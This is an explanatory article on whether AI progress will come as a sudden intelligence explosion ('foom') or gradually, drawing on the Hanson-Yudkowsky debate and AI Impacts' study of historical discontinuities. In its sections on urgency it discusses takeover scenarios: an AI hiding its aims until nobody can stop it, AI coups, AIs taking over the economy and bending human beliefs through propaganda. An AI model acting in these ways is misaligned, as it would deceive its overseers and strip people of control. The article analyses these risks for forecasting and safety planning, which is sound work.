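# How Likely Is a Sudden Intelligence Explosion Compared with Gradual AI Progress, and Which Scenarios Deserve Attention?

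## What counts as an intelligence explosion, and what are the alternatives?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway acceleration in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the work of improving AI, so that years of progress happen in months or less. In the most abrupt version, called "foom", one small project overtakes the rest of the world within hours to months. Many researchers expect something slower. AI might speed up science and the economy over years, spread through society over decades as electricity did, or stall for lack of money, chips or ideas. The dispute dates from the 1960s, and for a long time there was little evidence on either side. It has become more pressing now that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including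 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, urged governments to prepare for one.

### From Good's argument to "foom"

The argument goes back to 1965 and the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

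This reasoning implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. If each generation of machines brought half the gain of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, and there would be no explosion. The reasoning also doesn't establish when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. Good thought it more probable than not that one would arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. That forecast was wrong, but Good's argument about what such a machine could do did not depend on it.

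"Foom" entered the discussion through a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The word roughly imitates the noise of an explosion. Yudkowsky used it for a fast and local jump in ability, one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be so far ahead of everything else that it could quickly deliver technology that would take people decades to develop.

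Yudkowsky explained the mechanism by analogy to a bond. The total interest grows linearly if the owner spends each payment, but exponentially if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. Human researchers improve their machines but not their own brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be feeding its output back into its input. His 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* argued that such a loop should either peter out or "go foom" (improve explosively), because gradual improvement would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

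One reader objected that the growth constant in the bond equation can take any value, so no line separates fast from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could call the gentle path improbable while denying that any mathematics could predict the trajectory. He replied that astronomers can estimate how small a gap the asteroid Apophis must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where it will go. The reply is fair, but his estimate of how narrow the gentle path is still rests on intuition, and most later work on the subject has been an attempt to measure it.

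### Four properties that people run together

Foom combines four properties, any of which could occur without the others.

*Continuity* concerns whether progress stays on its past trend. A discontinuity is a break from that trend, measured by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If a test score has risen ten points a year and a new system raises it by fifty at once, the discontinuity equals five years of progress. It need not lead to an explosion, since the score may then go back to rising ten points a year.

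*Speed* is the length of the takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability. Writers use the terms for it inconsistently. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms, yet Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold for a two-year foom.

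*Locality* concerns who leads, and Hanson disagreed most on this point. He expected rapid change, guessing that the whole economy might double every week to month after machine intelligence arrived. But he doubted that a single team could achieve this by itself, and he has said that the urgency of AI risk depends on the odds that one could. Speed and locality both came up in an exchange about the two-year foom. Hanson remarked that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

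*Timing* concerns how soon any of this starts. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, separates "timelines", the wait until advanced AI arrives, from takeoff speed, the pace of change afterwards. The two can come in any combination, and the title of one essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, recommends an early start together with a slow climb. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI across most kinds of work.)

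Even careful writers mix up speed, continuity and locality. Christiano (2018) opens *Takeoff speeds* by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which he labels "fast takeoff", with a continuous acceleration distributed more widely. These two scenarios differ in all three respects.

### How a takeoff can be fast and still continuous

Chan and colleagues consider a case in which AI does all AI research and computing hardware stays fixed. They start from an estimate that better software alone halves the computing needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. Using past data on how research effort turns into progress, they find that each halving would take 76 percent as long as the one before. The second would take about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks.

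Nine doublings take some 17 months and multiply efficiency by 512. At the old constant pace, efficiency would have grown about 14-fold in the same time. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes around five weeks. Each doubling is a little quicker than the last, and weekly measurements of efficiency would never show a sudden jump.

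The example depends chiefly on the assumptions that improvements keep outpacing diminishing returns and that neither computing nor data runs short. If the doublings kept getting shorter indefinitely, an infinite amount of progress would fit into less than 19 months. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues say that the mathematics breaks down in that limit. The example still shows that progress can be continuous and very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous from one millimetre to the next but still very steep.

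### Two ways to draw the line

Christiano proposed a test for a slow takeoff based on world output, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. Growth in recent decades has been about 3 percent, a rate at which output doubles in about 23 years, so such a takeoff is slow only compared with foom. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somewhat worse AI should come before extremely capable AI and would already transform the economy.

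Statisticians could apply this test, but output can lag behind technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises this problem by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1 percent of output and doubles every six months, while the rest doesn't grow. Total output then grows 3 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 42 percent in the third and 118 percent in the fourth. Before that fourth year, output had grown by less than two thirds over four years. The takeoff was therefore fast by Christiano's test, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

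Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by the pace of AI progress itself, as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It could come from better hardware or software, but they concentrate on software because a better AI system can immediately be used for more research, whereas new chips require factories that take years to build. Their definition does not require a discontinuity or a single leader. They concede that a precise definition is tricky, partly because nobody knows how to weigh a cheaper system against a more capable one when measuring overall progress.

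Both definitions can also apply to the same future. Output might double over four years as AI spreads, and automated research might then set off an explosion. Christiano would count that takeoff as slow, because his test depends on what happens before the steepest part.

### Five trajectories

Sorting every possible future takes more than one criterion. The five trajectories below cover them all for a fixed period, such as the twenty years from 2026, if AI progress is measured against its pace in the mid-2020s.

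| Trajectory | What happens during the period | A sign an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local explosion (foom) | One initially small project outgrows the rest of the world combined in under a year | A project that had less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing a year ago now produces more than everyone else together |
| 2. Broad software explosion | Automated research on existing hardware makes three or more years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and no small project leaves everyone else behind within that time | The computing needed to train a model of fixed ability falls about 250-fold in a year, where about sixfold was normal, and several developers remain in contention |
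| 3. Gradual acceleration | AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace or more for at least three years, or world output doubles in under ten years | World output grows by more than 7 percent a year while chip plants and power stations multiply |
| 4. Steady progress | AI improves at about its recent pace and spreads over decades | Training efficiency still doubles every four or five months, and output still takes around twenty years to double |
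| 5. Stall | AI progress runs at less than half its earlier pace for at least three years | Training efficiency needs more than nine months to double, year after year |

Some futures would fit two descriptions, such as an explosion that follows a stall. Each future therefore counts as one trajectory, the highest row that fits, except that steady progress applies only when none of the other four does.

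The cut-offs are conventions, and a few cases fit them poorly. A giant company that pulled away from its rivals would count as a broad software explosion because it did not start small. Yudkowsky's secret project would also count as broad if it needed two years to overtake the world, though the word hardly suits it. An acceleration that depended on new chip factories would count as gradual, however steep it became. The one-year upper limit on a local explosion is close to current usage. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the classic scenario as a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power.

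The signs also differ in how much warning they give. A local explosion might become visible only after it was over, especially if the project kept quiet. Earlier signs are less useful for telling the scenarios apart. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose that planners revise their assumptions once AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Reaching that point would be evidence against a stall, but either an explosion or gradual acceleration could follow.

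### Probability, odds and conditional probability

The five trajectories are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. But having five categories is no reason to assign 20 percent to each. Yudkowsky tells of a man who made the same mistake, putting his chances of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability is 2 percent for a local explosion, 18 percent for a broad one, 40 percent for gradual acceleration, 30 percent for steady progress and 10 percent for a stall. The probability of an explosion of either kind is then 20 percent. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the odds of an explosion are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The *relative likelihood* of two scenarios is one probability divided by the other,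 so gradual acceleration is twenty times as likely as a local explosion. A scenario can therefore be improbable and still be more likely than any other single scenario.

Odds are easy to update on new evidence. Suppose an observation is twice as probable in a world heading for an explosion as in any other. Multiplying the old odds by two turns 1 to 4 into 1 to 2, which raises the probability from 20 percent to about 33. An observation that is equally probable either way doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it looks.

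A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. If the chance that AI fully automates AI research by some date is 50 percent, and the chance of an explosion given full automation is 40 percent, then the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. A forecaster who says "40 percent" and another who says "20 percent" may therefore agree, if only the first assumes full automation. Comparing forecasts requires checking the condition and the date attached to each.

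Conditions can also include people's decisions. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance gives an official little idea whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how a trajectory would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

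## Why should a scenario's odds affect how much attention it gets?

The probability of foom matters mainly if it would change how people prepare. Hanson has argued since 2017 that it matters a great deal, because foom is the main thing that could justify outsiders working on AI risk long before dangerous systems exist. He concludes that anyone who thinks foom is improbable should want much less of that work now. His argument depends heavily on the premise that work on the dangers of a more gradual future can wait.

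### Why Hanson would wait

Hanson starts with organisations such as firms, cities and nations, which are far more powerful than any individual and, taken as a whole, smarter. Yet people mostly keep them under control. They sue firms that break the law, take their custom elsewhere, shun people who violate norms and form political coalitions against those who threaten them. They don't rely on approving every action in advance or studying an organisation's motives. Hanson grants that these methods sometimes fail, as wars and revolutions show, but no organisation has yet destroyed the world.

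The people in charge have their own reasons to keep control, since an owner who loses it also loses the investment and may face lawsuits or retaliation. Everyone else can therefore leave most of the management to insiders, and Hanson expects the same to be true of AI. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he imagined an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do serious damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals also stage coups, and Hanson saw no reason to worry more about coups by AI.

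Foom is the exception because these checks work only if the rest of the world is stronger than whatever it is restraining. In Hanson's version, a small team's system comes to outdo everyone else combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving itself. No court could enforce a judgment against such a system, and no coalition could outmatch it. Safety would depend on how the team first designed the system, so outsiders would have to act before then.

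In a broad software explosion, however fast, rivals would remain to restrain one another, so outsiders would not have this reason to act early. In the earlier illustration, an explosion of either kind had a 20 percent chance, but Hanson's argument would apply only to the 2 percent chance of a local one.

He recognised one other motive for acting early, the wish to hold all future generations to present values, but he thought this very hard to do and not obviously worth doing. The remaining reason to act early was foom, a sudden intelligence explosion, which he considered improbable because innovation has mostly come in many small steps.

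### How suddenness changes the case for acting now

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson explained why people would have to start preparing early if human-level AI could arrive suddenly. If it is 200 years away on average and would arrive suddenly and without warning, there is about a 1 in 200 chance that it arrives in any given year, including next year. Hanson said that half a percent is high enough that someone had better do something. If human-level AI will instead be the sum of many small advances, the date might vary by 10 percent either way, and almost nothing would happen for 180 years. The chance that it arrives in the next decade is therefore nearly 5 percent in the sudden case and close to zero in the gradual case, although the average wait is the same.

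If AI arrives gradually, it helps to wait, because money saved now will buy more work later and people will know more about the problem. Hanson compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He conceded that engineers analyse accidents that never happen, but said they do so for a particular plant, where they can ask what follows if a specific pipe bursts. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later view that control efforts work best when people have "actual experience with concrete fielded systems".

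Hanson thought somebody had to follow a problem closely enough to say when it needs work, and that a dozen people might be enough, or a hundred at most. He objected that far more of the people who think seriously about the future had settled on this one scenario. He also feared that repeated alarms would teach the public to ignore a real one, just as he thought decades of premature enthusiasm had taught people to ignore space colonisation.

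### From a rule of thumb to a formula

Hanson told AI Impacts that effort should instead be roughly proportional to probability, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". Futurists would list many scenarios, divide their attention by likelihood, and then shift some of it towards those that turned out to be more extreme. He wanted these shifts to be modest, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is before exploring it. He hoped for a book of twenty chapters, with one on AI risk.

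A more general form of the rule multiplies three quantities:

*value of early effort on a scenario = probability × stakes × influence*

The *stakes* are how much better the good outcome is than the bad one. *Influence* is how much early effort raises the chance of the good outcome, compared with spending the same resources later. Multiplying stakes by influence gives the leverage of early effort for a scenario, and adding up the values for all scenarios gives the total value of early effort. Hanson described importance in nearly the same way, as extreme outcomes multiplied by the leverage available along the path, and warned that this multiplies a lot of uncertainty.

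If a scenario has a 2 percent chance and 1,000 units of value at stake, and early work raises the chance of a good outcome in it by one percentage point, that work is worth 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 0.2 units. In a scenario with a 40 percent chance, 800 units at stake and half a percentage point of influence, the work is worth 1.6 units, eight times as much. But if the influence in the likelier scenario were only 0.01 percentage points, the work there would be worth 0.032 units, less than work on the unlikely scenario.

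Dividing attention in proportion to probability therefore makes sense only when leverage is similar across scenarios and extra effort on any one of them brings diminishing returns. Hanson's 2017 argument also fits the formula. He could accept that a great deal is at stake in a gradual future and still put the value of early work there close to zero, because people who wait will do the work better. To answer him, critics must show that early work matters even if progress is gradual.

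### Reasons for urgency without foom

Some writers on AI risk had already stopped relying on a sudden jump. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* traced how the case changed after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom needed a discontinuity to let a single AI gain a decisive advantage, to stop developers from learning by trial and error, and to make it likely that an AI would hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, argued that AI is dangerous even without a jump, because human values will gradually lose influence over events if people put AIs with the wrong goals to work throughout the economy.

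A reader's summary of Adamczewski explains why Hanson's safeguards may not help against a gradual loss of control. Foom requires a gap between the leading AI and its nearest rival, but a gradual loss of control requires only a gap between AIs and people. Competition among AIs can close the first gap without narrowing the second. However, Adamczewski found the newer arguments less detailed than Bostrom's, and Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harm would amount to an existential catastrophe, which leaves the stakes unclear.

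Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, answered Hanson directly in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he drafted in August 2017 and posted in 2019. "Disjunctive" means that any one of the reasons would do. Each concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend:

- Property rights are unlikely to survive a large gap in ability between AIs and humans, even if many AIs share the lead.
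- Alignment is an extra constraint that makes an AI costlier to design and to run. If the first human-level AIs lack it, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AIs could take over the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones, leaving little time for a solution.
- Superintelligent AIs may follow soon after human-level ones, and could use propaganda or clever arguments to bend people's beliefs. Secure property would be little comfort to someone whose mind wasn't secure.

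These points affect different terms in the formula. The ones about property and persuasion mainly imply that a gradual future has higher stakes, and Hanson could accept them and still wait. The ones about catching up and lack of time concern influence, because they imply that work begun after human-level AI arrives might come too late. Those two are the better answer to Hanson, though Dai asserted them briefly and did not estimate how costly alignment would be.

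### Can a late start catch up?

The discussion under Dai's post centered on whether a large effort later can replace a small one now. Hanson argued that solving problems depends mostly on total resources and only a little on time, so society can devote a great deal of resources if signs of trouble appear. He also distrusted researchers' calls for more money for their own field, since researchers in most fields make such calls.

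Other participants doubted that effort can be compressed like this. One guessed that a software project's output grows with its duration multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If that is right, ten programmers working for ten years would get five times as much done as a hundred working for one year, although both use a hundred person-years. Matching the ten programmers' output in one year would take ten billion programmers. The same participant acknowledged that separate teams might do better on a problem that needs one breakthrough, since each team would have its own chance of finding it.

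Dai added that savings help only if the field lacks money. People in the field more often cited a shortage of talent, and researchers who stay out of alignment today do not increase the number available later. A funder who waits may have plenty of money but the same few qualified people to fund. Dai thought the safest approaches might also require answers to hard philosophical questions, which could take a century to find. Hanson doubted that philosophy would be much use and expected real progress to come from studying actual systems.

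Dai's main example was Christiano, who has put the chance of a takeoff that is fast by his own output test at about 30 percent, and the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20 percent. Christiano still considered alignment work urgent. His position shows that a person can consistently think a fast takeoff is unlikely and alignment work is urgent, though it doesn't show that he was right. Much of his disagreement with Hanson was about dates. Christiano gave a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35 percent within twenty. Hanson called those "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them. He wrote that AGI wasn't remotely close, and someone who believed that could decline to start alignment work even if convinced that a gradual takeoff would be dangerous.

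### Warnings that people might not use

The case for waiting also assumes that people will act on warnings. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, a gradual takeoff would make the transformation obvious before the situation became desperate, leaving time to prepare. In a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that Covid came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries let regulators keep to their usual pace and did not scramble to build more vaccine factories. The record was more mixed than he suggested, because regulators approved the first vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. The example still counts against assuming that a visible danger will bring an adequate response.

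*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes two ways attitudes might develop if AI improves gradually. Perhaps after a serious accident, everyone might come to see that AI, like nuclear power, needs elaborate precautions. Or years without a catastrophe might make every warning look alarmist, which the writer found more plausible. Small steps let engineers catch faults early, but the risks of many steps add up. If each of fifty successive upgrades carried an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 39 percent. The writer concluded that a slow takeoff is probably safer overall, but that people should still not neglect it in favour of preparing for a fast one.

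### What happens when foom's odds fall

Suppose new evidence cuts the probability of a local explosion from 20 percent to 2 percent and spreads the difference over the other trajectories. The figures below are invented, but they follow the formula, in which value is the product of probability, stakes and influence. Stakes are in arbitrary units, and influence is in percentage points.

| Trajectory | Stakes | Influence of early work | Probability before | Probability after | Value before | Value after |
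|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local explosion (foom) | 1,000 | 1.0 | 20% | 2% | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Broad software explosion | 1,000 | 0.8 | 10% | 18% | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| Gradual acceleration | 800 | 0.5 | 35% | 40% | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Steady progress | 200 | 0.5 | 25% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Stall | 200 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 100% | 100% | 4.45 | 3.54 |

When the chance of foom falls by nine tenths, the total value of early work falls by about a fifth. The larger change is in where that value lies, with foom's share dropping from 45 percent to 6 percent and the share of a broad software explosion rising from 18 percent to 41. A planner who had prepared only for foom should therefore move most of the effort to other scenarios but reduce the total only a little. If early work could influence only foom, roughly as Hanson argues, the total value would fall from 2.00 to 0.20, in exact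 proportion to foom's odds.

The size of the fall depends on *k*, the average leverage of early work in trajectories without foom, as a fraction of its leverage in foom. If *p* is the probability of foom, the total value is proportional to *p* + (1 − *p*)*k*. When *k* is 0.01, cutting *p* from 20 percent to 2 percent leaves 14 percent of the original value, which is close to Hanson's conclusion. The same cut leaves 42 percent when *k* is 0.1 and 85 percent when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is 1, the odds of foom don't affect the total.

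Hanson can therefore be right that foom is improbable and still be wrong about the value of early work, unless that work does almost no good in any other future. In 2019 he could plausibly think it did almost none, because AI was too far off for anyone to have concrete systems to study. Developers now have AI systems that write most of the code in their own companies, so people who accept his advice to wait for real systems can study those, whatever odds they give to foom.

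## Does the record of past technologies favour gradual change?

Estimates of the odds of a sudden explosion often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. The most thorough search for one is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and colleagues reconstructed the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies, and found only ten events in which a single advance was clearly more than a century ahead of the earlier trend. That rarity is evidence against a sudden explosion, but much weaker evidence against a fast, continuous acceleration.

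### How the researchers measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead, by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each candidate they looked for a measure with a long record, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean of seeds in a day. They avoided contrived measures and ones that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data and had not finished with about fifty when they wrote up the method. The study covers 38 trends in 21 areas.

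They measured each jump by extending the past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, calculating how many years the trend would have taken to reach the new level, and subtracting the years that had actually passed. They called a jump "large" if it exceeded a hundred years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend, rather than just falling off a line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

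Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a clear example of a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the record temperature rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year, reaching 35 kelvin in 1986. Most physicists had thought that theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1987 a ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper superconducted at 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old pace but took one, putting the record about 140 years ahead of the trend. The record then climbed by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before.

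### Ten jumps of more than a century

The researchers counted 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those came from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, launched 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
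| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
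| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these are records that few people were trying to break. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians and accepted a tiny payload in exchange for range. Across the study, features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else.

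The atomic bomb is the strongest example of sudden change, but even there the result depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence is weak. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. If that is right, AI progress should be smoother than the cases listed above, because AI developers care a great deal about both ability and cost. The two AI trends in the study fit this. Neither the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor the error rate of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped to start the deep learning boom in 2012, shows a jump of ten years' progress. However, the AlexNet comparison is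 weak because it rests on only two years of earlier results.

### How low is the base rate?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" and finds no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception. AI Impacts first published that judgement in 2018, when it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. "Extremely" looks too strong in light of the finished study, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which reported that jumps were more common than expected, "though still not that common". Twelve of the 38 trends studied (32 percent) contained at least one large, robust jump.

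A typical trend in the study had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or about 2 percent over twenty years. Yet such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in the study. Both the chance of a jump and the share of progress from jumps are probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps.

To avoid that problem, Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a Wikipedia list of fifty technologies that nobody had picked for their suddenness. Sempere judged that twelve had made a big jump and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which put the base rate at roughly 10 percent over a technology's lifetime. For AI, Sempere raised this to 30 percent, with a 2 percent chance in each year if a jump was coming at all, or about 10 percent over twenty years. Sempere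 admitted that the adjustment followed no principle, and based the judgements about the fifty technologies mainly on encyclopedia entries. A researcher from AI Impacts pointed out that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere within it is much more likely than a jump in any particular one.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumps

The 2008 foom debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed in person in June 2011, was largely about whether AI would follow this pattern. Hanson calls the issue "lumpiness". He argues that research on innovation shows most of its value comes from many small improvements, which many firms make and others then adopt. In his account, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a local explosion would instead start with one big innovation in software architecture.

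Hanson makes a similar point about firms in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist in every industry, whereas most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. A firm gains from doing a task itself only when outsiders would find it hard to coordinate with the rest of its work. Hanson discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will likewise consist of many narrow services from separate suppliers. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that systems trained as a whole tend to beat systems assembled from parts. Shah's view has held up better, since a single model now translates, writes code and recognises images. But several companies sell such models, so Hanson's doubts about a single winner still stand.

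Yudkowsky saw support for his view in AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that in 2017 learned Go without studying human games and rapidly surpassed every earlier player. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky had asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, and Hanson proposed a test based on citations. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field, their spread looks nearly the same in most fields. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, with a few large advances accounting for much of it, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson later noted that if citations reflect a paper's rank within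 its field rather than the size of its advance, every field would look alike however lumpy its progress was.

Even when progress consists of many small improvements, its effects can arrive all at once. One reader of Hanson's post observed that many of the improvements behind the atomic bomb added nothing to its yield individually, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

### What the human brain shows

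Yudkowsky's main example came from evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. The two species' brains share the same general plan, though the human brain is about three times as large, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. Natural selection worked on both species in the same slow way, with no sudden increase in selection pressure, so modest changes in design must have produced an enormous difference in what the brain could achieve. AI designers might find similar changes.

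Biologists have found changes of this kind. *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (Gadye, 2025) describes experiments in which chimpanzee neurons grown in dishes, which put out only one or two connecting wires, grew extra ones when researchers gave them stretches of DNA that had changed unusually fast in human evolution. The experiments don't show that the extra wiring improves reasoning. According to UTMB, a medical school in Texas, scientists believe that many small changes, not a single large one, built the human brain. That is compatible with both positions, since Hanson's claim is about the size of the steps and Yudkowsky's is about how much they added up to.

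AI Impacts has two replies. First, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not science or engineering, so the gap in those skills may show only that nothing had selected for them before. Engineers who aim for those skills should be able to build the equivalent of a chimpanzee-sized brain that reasons somewhat worse than a human. Paul Christiano made the same point in *Takeoff speeds*. Second, human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. People had modern brains for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. This second reply is less reassuring about AI, because it suggests that the human takeoff was slow only as a result of culture accumulating slowly. AI systems need not have that limit, since one system's learning can pass to millions of copies almost at once.

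### A mediocre self-improver comes first

Christiano argues for continuity without relying on historical counts. For most things, a slightly worse version is easier to make, so if many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first and profit from it. Likewise, before an AI that is excellent at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it, and its modest help will already have sped up research by the time the excellent one arrives. Companies where AI systems write most of the code but people still direct much of the research seem to be at that intermediate stage.

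Christiano's argument works only if the worse version of a technology is useful, and three quarters of a bridge, for example, carries no traffic. The argument also doesn't establish how long the worse version would come before the better one. A mediocre self-improver might precede an excellent one by ten years or by ten weeks. The argument therefore makes it unlikely that an explosion would begin before AI had changed anything, but the explosion could still be fast.

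AI Impacts collected eleven arguments for expecting a jump near human-level AI. Apart from those about brains, the main ones run as follows.

| Reason to expect a jump | Reply |
|---|---|
| Each improvement in AI makes the next one easier | Feedback loops are common, and very few run fast and far enough to dominate |
| Intelligence may rest on one simple idea | People have discovered many simple ideas, and jumps have still been rare |
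| One finished system can become millions of copies | The copies replace slightly worse software that already runs on many machines |
| The first AGI may start far up some new scale | If the new ability matters, it should also show up as a jump on some older, broader measure, and such jumps are rare |
| An AI good enough to do a whole job will be far better than people at parts of it | Every new process has this effect, and people can often use the strong parts earlier |
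| A small technical gain may cross a threshold with a large payoff | Investors will spend heavily to reach a valuable threshold, so the higher cost eats up much of the gain |
| Overtaking humans may itself be such a threshold | People differ in skill, and machines overtake them at different tasks at different times |

Several of the replies take the form "if this caused jumps, we would see more of them". These replies assume that the base rate of jumps is low, so they aren't independent evidence for it, and the rate turned out to be higher than the group thought when it wrote them. The reply about copies is stronger now than in 2018, because millions of people already use slightly worse AI systems that a better one would replace.

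### How a smooth trend can hide a jump

The 1919 flight shows how steady improvement can produce a sudden result. Ocean liners had held the record for crossing the Atlantic, and by 1909 the fastest averaged about 30 miles an hour. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could already fly at roughly that speed in 1903, but only for hundreds of feet. Aircraft then improved in speed and range each year without affecting the record, because none could make the crossing. When their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed, sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Grace estimates that a Wright Flyer with enough range in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. AI Impacts puts the jump in 1919 at 351 years.

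Ballistic missiles followed the same pattern. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel at about 7,000 knots, so the first to cross was bound to be much faster than aircraft. Grace thinks anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

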